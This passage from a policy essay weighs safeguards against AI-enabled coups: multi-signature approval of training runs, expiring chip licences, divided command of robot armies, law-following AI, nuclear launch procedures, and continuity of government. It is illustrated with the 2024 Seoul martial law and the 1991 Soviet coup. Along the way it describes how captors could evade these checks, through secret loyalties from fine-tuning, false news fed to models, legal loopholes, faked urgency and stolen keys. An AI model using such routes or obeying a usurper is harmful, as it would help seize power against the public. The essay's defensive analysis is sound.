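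Delay may cost more than salaries. Medium-sized experiments might wait a day, releases two or three days and a main run two weeks. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025. Spread over four years, the price of 100,000 such chips is about $2 million a day, so leaving them idle for two weeks would waste about $30 million. The developer can avoid most of this by reviewing the next run while the chips are busy with the current one, unless researchers change the plan at the last moment, which is when executives would be most tempted to waive the rule.

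The company might hope to drop human review once its record is good enough. *Counting the Bandages* proposes a rule of thumb for how many clean audits it should collect first, which is three divided by the highest error rate it could accept without review. If the company could accept one bad release in 1,000, it would need 3,000 clean audits, which would take more than six years at nine releases a week. Even then, the record would mostly reflect honest mistakes, and a captor could wait until the reviews stopped before acting.

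### Moving the check into the chip

A scheduler is software, so its administrator may be able to make it accept a job with no signatures. The approval workflows that the draft SL5 standard allows may have the same weakness. Several researchers therefore propose building the signature check into the chips.

One method is to give chips licences that expire. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a chip that periodically sends certificates about its work and loses some of its functions if no confirmation comes back in time. Ansari describes a RAND design in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. If the licence required several parties' signatures, no single administrator could renew it.

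*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate device called a flexHEG. A second processor, in the same tamper-proof enclosure as the AI chip, monitors all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. It could count the operations in a training run and stop the run at a set total unless the chip's owner had a licence to continue. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. The chip's owner, a group of governments or anyone in between could set the rules. Owners might have to install an update every three months or so to keep the chip working, which would make the power to issue updates another control point.

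In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of flexHEGs was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules could be. A year later, Ansari still classed flexHEGs and expiring licences as plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari found no prototype at all for requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically, and rated that idea "speculative", the lowest of four ratings. Unsettled questions include who chooses the signatories and what happens when one does not respond.

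Ansari quotes an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip counters that measure computation, and another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. Had work begun in earnest in April 2026, enough of them would be in use some time between late 2031 and 2034.

American lawmakers have focused more on where chips are than on what they compute. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in March to make chipmakers do more to prevent smuggling to China. By July, the Chip Security Act was due to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Work on tracking chips might later help with licensing, but neither measure would require anyone's approval for a training run.

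Even perfect hardware could not detect a secret loyalty in the data the approvers signed for. A licensing system would also give its operators the dangerous power to switch off other people's chips.

### Approval by several states

So far the approvers have mostly worked for the developer or its country's government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would bring in a rival power. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so.

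| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from agreed exceptions |

For the middle group, the developer would first report all its code and data and an estimate of the computing power needed. Inspectors from both countries would then have to approve the run in writing at the data centre. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes, but they could not take any data away. An international technical body would agree in advance which small changes engineers could make during the run, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The draft relies on inspectors because suitable chips do not exist. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on these chips since a 2024 study, and thought the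 most relevant estimate was two to five more years of development.

This is a 2-of-2 rule, so either government can block any run in the middle group. Deadlock is acceptable in a treaty meant to hold AI back, but it would be a lockout for a company with a product to deliver. An American developer would also have to show its training data to Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

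The treaty would make it harder for one head of government to build a far stronger model openly and alone. It would do little to stop someone from tampering with an existing model, because the fine-tuning job described earlier uses less than a thousandth of the computing power that triggers an inspection. The governing council initially has only the two governments as members, and they can change the limits together, so other countries would depend on the two continuing to disagree.

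### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement as a model for sharing decisions about AI between countries. Roosevelt and Churchill signed it in August 1943, when the United States and Britain were combining their work on the atomic bomb. Each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else, or give anyone else information about it, without the other's consent. A joint committee with American, British and Canadian members oversaw the collaboration.

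The committee recorded Britain's consent to the use of the bomb against Japan in July 1945, about a month before Hiroshima. By then the United States had built the factories and the weapons and possessed both. If Britain had refused, only the promise would have prevented the United States from going ahead.

The promise did not last long after the war. The agreement was secret, and few members of Congress knew what Roosevelt had signed when they passed a law in 1946 that cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain. When leading senators learned of the British veto in 1947, they insisted on ending it. Britain gave it up in January 1948 in return for limited technical cooperation. Under the same arrangement, the United States got the Belgian Congo's uranium production over the next two years, which it had previously shared with Britain.

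A requirement for foreign approval of a training run would be just as fragile if the chips, staff and weights were all in one country, because the host government could start the run without that approval. Expiring chip licences would change this, if they worked, because the chips would stop unless the partner renewed the licences. Until such licences work, a partner's bargaining power depends on what the host still needs from it, as Britain's partly depended on uranium. Countries that supply advanced chips, or the machines that make them, have some of this power. But it works slowly, since a government with enough chips can finish the run before it needs more.

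## Dividing command over military and government AI

Approval rules for training determine what an AI system is like when it enters service. Someone still has to give it orders afterwards, and anyone who seizes that authority may not need to tamper with the system.

In human institutions, orders pass through people who can refuse them. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, before the next in line carried out the order. The refusals only delayed the dismissal, but they alerted the country, and the outcry helped end Nixon's presidency. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from July 2026, gives the more recent example of the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024, and adds that big bureaucracies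 also restrain leaders by being slow. AI that does the work of officials and soldiers could remove both checks.

The US military already relies on AI to choose targets. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which pools the military's data and helps commanders find and select targets. It also describes programmes to build drones that keep attacking after they lose contact with their operators. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time.

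### Where an order could stop

Suppose an army has 10,000 armed robots, and a president orders them to surround the legislature. If the robots obey the president directly, nobody can refuse. Forethought's 2025 study of AI-enabled coups and its 2026 article suggest several ways to make such an order harder to carry out.

| Design | How the order travels | Where it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups | From the president through generals to 200 officers, who may each command only 50 robots | Each officer can hold back 50 robots |
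| Several approvers | From the president to a panel, whose signatures the robots check | The panel can refuse, or a court can veto the order |
| Geofence | From the president to the robots, which check where they are | The robots do not operate inside the country |
| Off switch | From the president to the robots, which start to move | Whoever holds the switch shuts them down |
| Law-following AI | From the president to the robots, which assess whether the order is legal | The robots refuse |

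Dividing military robots into small groups preserves today's chain of command, because generals can reach the robots only through junior officers. But a coup may take very little force, so a plotter may need few of these officers. Forethought notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. If everyone else stood aside, one officer with 50 robots might be enough.

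Suppose instead that the plotters need a tenth of the robots, and therefore 20 of the 200 officers. If each officer independently has a 5% chance of obeying, the plotters have about a 0.3% chance of getting 20. If each has a 10% chance, the plotters' odds are slightly better than even. A general who chooses the officers could easily raise each one's chance of obeying from 5% to 10%.

If orders needed several signatures, the robots would not carry out any order that lacked them. Forethought suggests requiring more signatures for larger changes in strategy. As with shares of a key, the signatures protect little if the president can replace the signers. Signers would be harder to replace if the legislature and the courts appointed some of them. But under a 3-of-5 rule, any three signers could leave the army idle during an invasion by refusing to sign.

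The geofence would enforce a rule, which Forethought proposes more tentatively, that AI weapons could never fire on the country's own citizens. They could operate at home only against foreign invaders or other AI systems, and only human soldiers would deal with an insurrection. This keeps people in the role where their refusal matters most. But someone has to define who counts as an invader for the robots, and an attacker can fake the satellite signals a robot uses to locate itself. Someone could also get around the rule with civilian robots, so Forethought wants similar safeguards for any machines that could quickly be converted into a fighting force.

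Forethought wants the off switch to be hard-coded so that it works even if a robot's neural network has a secret loyalty. If ten switches each covered a tenth of the robots, seizing one would give an attacker much less control than seizing a single switch for the whole army. However, defenders would then need several switch holders to stop a large coup.

American lawmakers are considering a more centralised command. Common Dreams reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would allow a single command for robotic and autonomous systems, mainly to speed up their adoption. The committee's chairman says it would standardise how all the armed services use unmanned systems in combat. Shared standards make armed forces easier to run, but they also make it more likely that one flaw or one corrupt official affects all of them.

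### Several suppliers

None of these designs would help much if the robots secretly obeyed their manufacturer. Forethought's remedy is to use several suppliers, which works only if no single supplier provides enough robots for a coup.

That could take many suppliers. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon engaged OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in July 2025 to develop prototype AI agents, and that its AI spending goes increasingly to a handful of firms. If four companies each supplied a quarter of an army's robots, any one company's share would be well over the tenth that Davidson thinks could be enough if the rest do nothing. The other three-quarters would protect the state only if somebody could quickly order them to resist.

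Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace one that objects. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected these limits on 27 February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered its model, Claude, removed from all military systems.

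OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the company's national security chief argued that the deal was sound because the military could use the models only through the cloud and so could not build them into weapons. Cloud-only access restricts where a model runs, but a model in a data centre could still help plan an operation or choose its targets.

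Forethought argued in 2025 that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. The dispute supports this, since Anthropic kept its terms. But the government could turn to other suppliers, so one supplier's refusal restrains a head of government only if the others refuse too.

### Training AI to put the law above orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the refusal into the systems themselves. AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts would refuse illegal actions, even when the people they work for would benefit. The idea borrows from the law on human agents, which assumes that people who act for somebody else still have their own duty to obey the law (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025).

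Law has some advantages over ethics as a standard for machines. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* points out that law comes from a small set of authoritative texts, is usually more precise than moral rules, and has established procedures for settling disagreements. The *Proceedings* also suggests that law-following may matter most in government, because it prevents illegal acts. A court judgment would be little use after a coup had succeeded. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to give agents government power only after verifying that they will obey the law even when told not to.

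One way a captor could try to get around this is to take only steps that are individually legal. Another is to deceive the system about the facts, for example by reporting that terrorists have seized the legislature. Forethought expects AI systems to have less context than people and to be easier to fool, and someone with enough access could fine-tune them on false news.

The third is to find a legal argument that the system accepts. Forethought warns that a leader with exclusive access to powerful AI could search for a loophole that human soldiers would never take seriously. Soldiers would also disagree about a dubious order, whereas 10,000 copies of one model would probably all reach the same conclusion, so an argument that persuaded one copy would probably persuade the whole army. Using several different models would reduce this risk. So would testing them beforehand on a very wide range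 of strange cases, which is Forethought's firmest recommendation.

Its 2026 article lists open questions, such as which laws the systems should follow and how they should judge whether an action is likely to break one. A narrower rule would only forbid the systems to help undermine the constitutional order, although that is also hard to assess. The Pentagon's stated position seems compatible with some version of these rules. Toh and Ayoub quote its demand for freedom from company policies that "may limit lawful military applications", in which the Pentagon accepts the law as a limit. It does not specify who decides what is lawful, and if the president's own lawyers decide, the limit would not restrain the president.

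### Nuclear weapons: many keys, one decision

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, because governments have spent decades trying to ensure that nobody can use them without authorisation. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In a launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another centre must normally do the same before a missile can launch.

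In the early 1960s the United States began adding coded locks, called permissive action links, to its nuclear weapons. A weapon with such a lock will not arm without a code from higher command. The first locks went on weapons in Europe, where allied troops worked close to American warheads. Mutineers or thieves who seized a locked weapon would probably be unable to set it off.

An order to launch travels like this:

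1. The president decides, after consulting anyone or no one.
2. The president reads out a code from a card to prove their identity to the military command centre.
3. The command centre sends the crews a short coded message.
4. The crews compare it with codes in their safe. If they match, the officers turn their switches.

Every check after the first step tests whether the order is genuine. Neither Congress nor the secretary of defence has to agree. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, and some senior commanders have said they would, but the procedure gives the crews no information for judging whether an order is legal. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

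Suppose a plotter has stolen the launch codes and needs the help of four officers in two crews. If the chance of winning over each officer is an independent 10%, the chance of winning over all four is one in 10,000. A president who wants to launch doesn't need to win anyone over, because the officers have trained to turn their switches for any genuine order. The United States has split the execution of a launch among many people but left the decision to one. A robot army with 200 officers would have the same weakness if each officer passed on any order with the right signature.

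Splitting the decision itself requires other people who can judge the order and refuse it. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the secretary of defence certify that a nuclear launch order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal. Two more people would then see the order before the crews do. But the president appoints both and can replace them, and when Nixon ordered the Watergate special prosecutor fired, the third official he turned to complied.

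The locks also show how military pressure can weaken a safeguard. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that the Air Force kept the Minuteman unlocking codes set to all zeros for years so that they would not delay a wartime launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code.

### What rival armies have done for rulers

Rulers who fear their own soldiers have often divided command more crudely, by creating a second armed force. This practice, called counterbalancing, keeps forces under separate command so that none can seize the state alone. James Quinlivan's 1999 article *Coup-Proofing* describes how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria built parallel armies, gave sensitive posts to people tied to them by family or religion, and set several security agencies to watch the armed forces and each other.

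All three regimes had survived for a long time, so Quinlivan's cases are better evidence of how the method works than of how often it works. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, makes the same criticism of many earlier studies. She compiled data from more than 2,200 sources on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. Comparing successes with failures, she found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance.

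De Bruin also examined sixteen coup attempts closely, of which twelve failed. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, but sixteen cases are too few to measure how much rival forces reduce that rate. They are more useful for explaining how rival forces prevent coups. *Preventing Coups d’état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that incentives for some soldiers to resist matter more than the difficulty of planning together when officers from different forces rarely meet. A presidential guard, for example, knows that the new rulers would probably disband it.

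Robots have no jobs to lose, so fear of job loss would not lead two robot armies under separate command to resist each other. Their human commanders might resist if each expected to lose their position after a coup. Otherwise, the designers would have to program the robots to resist, which again raises the problem of defining a coup for the machines.

Counterbalancing does not seem to discourage coup attempts, although a lower chance of success should make them rarer. De Bruin found that attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. She suggests that the regular army resents its rival, but she could not rule out that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. Attempts were more likely after rulers created militias or intelligence services, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect.

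If a coup is attempted, the presence of a rival armed force makes civil war more likely. De Bruin contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into war. Two automated armies could pose the same danger, and might fight each other before anyone had time to negotiate.

Other researchers are less convinced that counterbalancing works. *Coup-proofing*, a review article, describes the evidence as inconsistent. It cites a 2012 study by Jonathan Powell, who found no significant link between the number of ground combat forces and either coup attempts or their outcomes. However, Powell's doctoral dissertation concluded that coup-proofing in general does prevent coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and argues that coup-proofing gives rulers more time but leaves the underlying risk high. Gutmann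 reviewed De Bruin's book in a piece published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. He says his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing, and asks how her results would change if it were measured differently.

Even if De Bruin is right, her evidence is about protecting rulers from their armies. She says her book covers traditional military coups, not self-coups, in which leaders in office seize more power, and focuses on countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. A presidential guard that reports directly to the president would be useful to a president attempting a self-coup. A second robot army could protect a country from its own head of government only if somebody else commanded it.

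### The cost in battle

Armies built to prevent coups tend to fight badly. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, found that the more effort a country put into coup-proofing relative to its opponent, the worse it performed on the battlefield. Narang and Talmadge, in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, found that states that coup-proofed their armies, or gave them a large role in domestic affairs, were substantially less likely to win wars, even after accounting for regime type and material strength.

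Both studies measure much more than divided command. Narang and Talmadge's data came from thirteen questions. The Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* lists some of them, including whether soldiers receive political indoctrination and whether an agency spies on them. A country could divide command over its robots without doing either.

Pilster and Böhmelt blame the poor performance on weaker leadership, less initiative and worse coordination between units. The first two problems may matter less for robots, which are not promoted for loyalty instead of skill. Coordination would still suffer if neighbouring groups of robots answered to different officers and could not share data. An army might reduce this problem by letting the groups share data while keeping their orders separate, although a shared network would give hackers a way into all of them.

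Weakening the army in this way may also create other dangers. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders who do so compensate by forming alliances or pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### Matching approval to the stakes

The most obvious objection to dividing command is that it slows decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy, partly because AI handles information faster than any human team, which shortens commanders' decision time. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away will arrive in 50 seconds, so a defence that needed three signatures before firing would be too slow to stop it. The same reasoning supports the US president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, since missiles from Russia could arrive in about half an hour.

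But few of the orders a coup requires are that urgent. Shooting down a missile takes seconds and does little to help anyone seize a government. Moving robots into the capital helps a great deal, and can usually wait for several people to agree. An army could therefore set different rules for different orders, for example:

| Order | Time available | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down incoming missiles or drones | Seconds | Given in advance, for those targets only |
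| Attack a target in an agreed war zone | Minutes | The officer in charge of that group |
| Open a new front | Hours or days | Several senior officers |
| Use armed robots inside the country | Hours or days | A panel with members from outside the executive, and a possible court veto |
| Change these rules | Weeks | The panel and the legislature |

A similar distinction would work for nuclear weapons. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before a president can use them first, while still letting the president order retaliation alone.

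A captor would try to make a slow order look like a fast one, perhaps by declaring an emergency. The robots should therefore choose the rule from facts they can check, such as the location, the type of target and the number of robots, and ignore any claim of urgency in the order. The command software should also add up related orders, as a training scheduler adds up computation, so that nobody can move an army into the capital by sending 50 robots at a time.

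One hard case would be an enemy launching drones from inside the country, because a defender might have only seconds to respond. Allowing the robots to shoot down drones in flight, but not to attack people, would cover much of this. Forethought accepts that some of its rules could slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy is of little use if the democracy loses to a foreign rival. It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce military strength only slightly. Slow approval for domestic use seems to fit, because it gives a foreign army very little advantage.

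The power to change the rules, in the last row of the table, needs the most protection, because anyone who held it alone could remove every other approval with a software update. The robots should therefore reject any update that isn't signed by both the panel and the legislature.

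## Continuity of government when AI carries out orders

An army that needs signatures from a president or a panel may be unable to act if the signers are dead or out of contact. Continuity of government means the arrangements that keep lawful authority working when an attack kills, captures or cuts off its usual holders. The United States developed much of its continuity planning to prepare for nuclear war, in which an enemy could destroy the capital in minutes. The same arrangements lower the payoff of seizing control, because kidnapping a leader achieves little if a lawful successor takes over the same day.

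### The parts of a continuity plan

An order of succession determines who takes over. In the United States, the vice president is first in line. If there is no vice president either, the U.S. Code's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024) passes the president's powers to the Speaker of the House, who must resign from Congress to accept them. The president pro tempore of the Senate and the heads of the fifteen departments follow, for a total of 18 possible successors.

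Delegating authority in advance lets somebody act before a successor is ready. For example, a government might authorise air-defence officers to shoot down missiles if they lose contact with the capital. Keeping leaders at separate sites prevents one attack from reaching them all, which is why one cabinet member stays away when the president addresses Congress. Authentication lets the people or machines that receive an order check that it comes from someone with the lawful authority to give it. A plan also needs a way to end temporary powers and return to normal rule.

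After the attacks of September 2001, two Washington think tanks set up a private commission to look for gaps in these arrangements. In 2003 it proposed a constitutional amendment for refilling the House after a mass killing, since only elections can fill House seats. Under House precedents, a quorum is a majority of the members still alive. If five survived, three would be a quorum, and two of those three could elect a Speaker, who would come before every surviving cabinet member in the line of succession to the presidency.

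The Continuity of Government Commission's *The Continuity of the Presidency* (2009) addressed presidential succession. According to The Contrarian's *Our Perilous Succession Process*, the commission wanted to remove congressional leaders from the line and add successors who live outside Washington, chosen by the president with the Senate's consent. A second commission, formed in 2021, also wanted to remove the leaders but would have drawn successors only from the cabinet. The Ripon Forum reports that Congress enacted none of the first commission's recommendations.

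One argument for removing congressional leaders from the presidential line of succession is that their place in it can increase the payoff of assassination. If the Speaker belongs to the other party, killing the president and vice president changes which party governs. The Contrarian also points out that a Speaker can displace a cabinet member who is acting as president, and could dictate policy by threatening to do so.

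### Eighteen successors, eighteen keys

A longer line of succession makes killing the leader less useful, but it also gives a usurper more positions from which to claim authority. Suppose each of 18 successors holds a key that an AI system obeys, and a usurper has an independent 1% chance of stealing each key. The usurper then has about a 17% chance of getting at least one.

Ranking the successors prevents this only if the machine can verify that everyone ahead of a successor is unable to command. For the secretary of agriculture, that means the president and the eight people next in line. A key can prove that a message comes from the secretary, but not that those nine people are unable to command. Human officers would make telephone calls, watch the news and ask each other what was going on. A machine needs a rule about what counts as proof, and a usurper could use that rule to work out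 what to fake.

### Martial law in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, already commanded the armed forces when he declared martial law in December 2024, so he did not have to fake his authority. The constitution let him declare martial law, but according to Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law*, a president must lift it if a majority of the National Assembly asks. The Assembly has 300 members, so 151 of them could require him to lift it if they managed to meet.

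On the evening of 3 December, Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that the cabinet was supposed to deliberate, but several of those present testified that he merely informed them. He declared martial law at 22:27. Daum's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed* gives defence ministry data on the size of the force he used.

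The troops went to the Assembly and the National Election Commission. The ruling that later removed Yoon from office also describes efforts to locate the Assembly's Speaker, party leaders and recently retired senior judges for possible arrest (The Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*).

Won (2025) recounts in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* how several people obstructed these orders. At 22:46 Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused to let the helicopters into Seoul's airspace because nobody would clearly explain their purpose, and he refused twice more. Won puts the delay at 40 minutes, but Kang and Kim (2026) obtained radio transcripts for *We’re going to the National Assembly one more time* that show a shorter wait in the air, from about 22:59 to 23:11. Seven military lawyers objected to seizing the election commission's servers, but troops still entered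 the building and photographed the computer system. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored an order to help with arrests.

Thousands of civilians blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers climb the Assembly's walls, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025). Aides barricaded the building with office furniture. Troops broke in through the windows at about 00:30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possibility of Elite Personnel from Subangsa Special Task Force*. Between 00:50 and 01:00, a general passed on the president's order to drag the lawmakers out and, if necessary, cut off the electricity. At about 01:02, all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law. A helicopter with more troops landed at 01:14 and left three minutes later. Yoon's cabinet lifted martial law about six hours after he declared it.

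The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him 111 days later. In February 2026 a trial court sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection, and both sides appealed, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for bypassing the cabinet. On 4 December an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for sending drones into North Korea. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that he hoped to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law.

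Courts and prosecutors have found it hard to say who resisted. Won praises the national police chief for not arresting lawmakers, but he had also sent officers to seal off the Assembly, and the trial court sentenced him to 12 years. Won also praises Colonel Cho Sung-hyun for holding his troops back at a bridge. One special prosecutor considered Cho's conduct passive or a refusal and did not charge him. A second special prosecutor indicted him in August 2026 for his part in the deployment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*.

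### If robots had gone to the Assembly

Automated forces might have changed the outcome, though this is conjecture. Lawmakers had 155 minutes between the declaration and the vote, partly because people were slow to carry out orders. One account in The Asia Business Daily says that two airborne units arrived 48 minutes late because another unit had expected a cancellation and neglected to prepare. Robots that obeyed the president's credentials would not have been delayed in this way. Keeping out another 40 lawmakers would have been enough to prevent a majority.

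Robots could have done better than the soldiers under a different rule, one that treated a resolution signed by the Assembly as cancelling their orders. They would then have left at 01:02. Yoon, by contrast, told a commander to keep trying to enter the building even if the motion passed, and said he could declare martial law two or three more times, according to testimony in Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*. In 1952, another South Korean president ignored such a vote, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*.

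However, a rule that lets the Assembly cancel orders gives a president even more reason to stop it from meeting. It would be safer to make any armed deployment inside the country expire after three hours unless the Assembly approved it. If the president blockaded the Assembly, it couldn't approve the deployment, and the deployment would end. The same rule could require the Assembly's advance approval for a second declaration within a month.

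Lawmakers would need a way to meet and sign elsewhere, because the plotters might cut the power. An enemy could also end a genuine emergency deployment by scattering the Assembly. Human police and soldiers would then have to take over, so the country could not automate all of their jobs.

### The Soviet nuclear terminals

When plotters tried to replace the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, in August 1991, the country's nuclear command system depended on three linked terminals. Gorbachev had one in a briefcase, and the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff had the others. Tsypkin (2004) translates the prosecutors' evidence about what happened to the terminals in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*.

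At 16:32 on 18 August, the officers guarding the nuclear briefcase near Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea lost all their lines except a radio telephone. The KGB, the security service that ran his communications, had cut him off. About ten minutes later, a general in the plot told the officers that the cutoff was deliberate and would last 24 hours. In Moscow, the colonel responsible for the briefcase system learned of the failure after 17:00 and went home as usual, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*. At 07:45 the next morning, his duty officer blamed the failure on a rock slide.

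By then the plotters had announced that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice president, Gennady Yanaev, had taken over. The colonel received orders at 08:30 to bring the briefcase back to Moscow. The briefcase's crew left the residence by 14:00 and took off at 19:40, having erased the terminal's memory. Gorbachev regained control only after he returned to Moscow early on 22 August.

Soviet rules provided a backup terminal for Yanaev as the legal successor, but Tsypkin thinks the military never activated it. Yanaev's authority looked doubtful, and his hands shook at a press conference. The commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block any orders from the plotters. Operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining terminals.

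The evidence conflicts about who could still have launched a missile. The colonel testified that the system could not work without the president's terminal, but a senior defence official said the General Staff could retaliate without presidential approval. The Moscow Times offers an explanation by distinguishing codes that authorise a launch from codes that physically enable one. The generals controlled the enabling codes, so they may not have needed the briefcases. The chief of the General Staff later said that he had changed the codes and shut the politicians out. Tsypkin counts him among the coup's supporters, so he had reason to present himself as responsible.

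Delegation had kept the Soviet deterrent working but left the generals in control of it. Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about this on 2 September, but the answers did not reassure him, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

A machine might have handled Yanaev's claim worse, though this too is conjecture. Yanaev was the designated successor, and a machine could easily have confirmed his identity. If it had then treated the president's silence as proof of incapacity, the plotters could have transferred command to Yanaev by cutting a telephone line. The briefcase officers heard on a borrowed radio that Gorbachev was ill, but they knew he was in good health and due to fly to Moscow that day. A safer rule would require positive evidence of incapacity from people outside the successor's control, and several independent lines to the president.

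Boris Yeltsin, Russia's next leader, broke up the KGB and gave its communications and bodyguards to different agencies. By 2004 Vladimir Putin had put both under one protection service that answered only to the president. Tsypkin thinks this made it hard to cut off Putin's communications. But if someone took control of that service, a single agency could again isolate the president.

### Two genuine keys

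Even good evidence may leave two people with plausible claims to command. Suppose a bomb destroys the White House at 09:00 and the president disappears. At 10:00 the vice president takes command, with signatures from eight of the fifteen department heads. At 11:00 the armed forces' AI systems receive an order, signed with the president's genuine key, to have robots arrest the vice president for allegedly planting the bomb. The vice president, whose key is also genuine, replies that kidnappers are forcing the president to sign.

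*Planning for Presidential Continuity* (Goldstein, 2020) examines the 25th Amendment, American law's partial answer to this problem. The vice president and a majority of department heads can declare the president unable to serve. If the president disagrees and they reaffirm their declaration within four days, Congress has about three weeks to decide, during which the vice president stays in charge. Keeping the president out takes a two-thirds vote of both houses. AI systems could check the signatures on a declaration, but they would also need instructions for the hours when signatures are missing or in dispute.

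| Default | What a usurper gets | Cost during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the last valid key | Full command, if the usurper controls the president or the key | Little if the president is free, but nobody can give orders if the president is dead |
| Freeze | A way to disarm the state by making a rival claim | Nothing shoots back |
| Continue only essential services | A calm country, but no new forces | Air defences work, but the army cannot counterattack |
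| Wait for a court or legislature | Time, and a known building to blockade | No new orders for hours or months |

An AI military that keeps obeying the last valid key, the president's, would defeat a coup led by the vice president. But the same rule would give kidnappers control of the military if they held the president. A secret code that signals duress would help in a kidnapping, provided the president dared to use it.

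Freezing a system favours whoever has forces outside it. A plotter with 500 ordinary soldiers could not defeat 10,000 robots, but might not have to if a false claim switched the robots off. A foreign enemy could forge such a claim just before attacking.

A court can take months to settle who holds office. After Yoon's impeachment, the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, became acting president, and the Assembly impeached him too on 27 December. Yoon's party argued that removing an acting president took 200 votes, but the Speaker applied the ordinary threshold of 151. The Constitutional Court reinstated Han 87 days later, as Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025) reports. In the same ruling, most justices accepted the 151-vote threshold. Han had stepped aside while he waited for the ruling. If he had refused, two people would have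 had arguable claims to command the army for almost three months.

The best immediate response therefore seems to be to continue only essential services until a legislature or court settles the dispute. AI systems would intercept missiles and keep hospitals, electricity and telephones working, but refuse orders to move forces or arrest anyone. The law could name an interim commander whose only power is to order a defence against foreign troops.

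Machines that keep paying salaries and running the trains still help a usurper somewhat. Without them, clerks and engineers could make the country ungovernable by refusing to work. The government must also decide who can trigger the default. If any of 18 successors could do it alone, one stolen key would be enough to halt the army's operations. Requiring three signatures from different branches of government would make the trigger harder to abuse.

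### Expiry dates and delays

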